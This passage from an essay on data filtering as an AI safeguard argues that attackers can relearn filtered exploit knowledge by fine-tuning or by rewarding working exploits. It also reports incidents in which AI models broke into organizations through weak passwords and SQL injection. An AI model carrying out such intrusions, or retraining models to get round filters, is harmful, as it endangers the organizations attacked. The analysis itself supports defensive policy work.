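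A filter affects only the models of developers who adopt it, so attackers can choose a model without one. Defenders who follow a company's rules would be left with a weaker tool unless the company also offered an unfiltered version.

Relearning is probably easier in software than in biology. O'Brien and colleagues' longest retraining took only about 17 hours on two AI processors. They argue that collecting good text is harder, citing the more than $200,000 it cost to make the WMDP questions and datasets. An attacker who wants to teach a model about exploits can download public writeups and exploit code for free. An attacker could also skip the explanations and reward the model for each working exploit. Testing whether an exploit works is quick and cheap, and biology has no comparable test.

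Some attacks need very little of this knowledge. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations. Onyxdigital reports that the models used weak passwords, pages that required no login, an exposed debugging page and SQL injection, and that Anthropic said they had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities. A model trained without exploit writeups could still try weak passwords, and any textbook that teaches programmers to prevent SQL injection also describes it.
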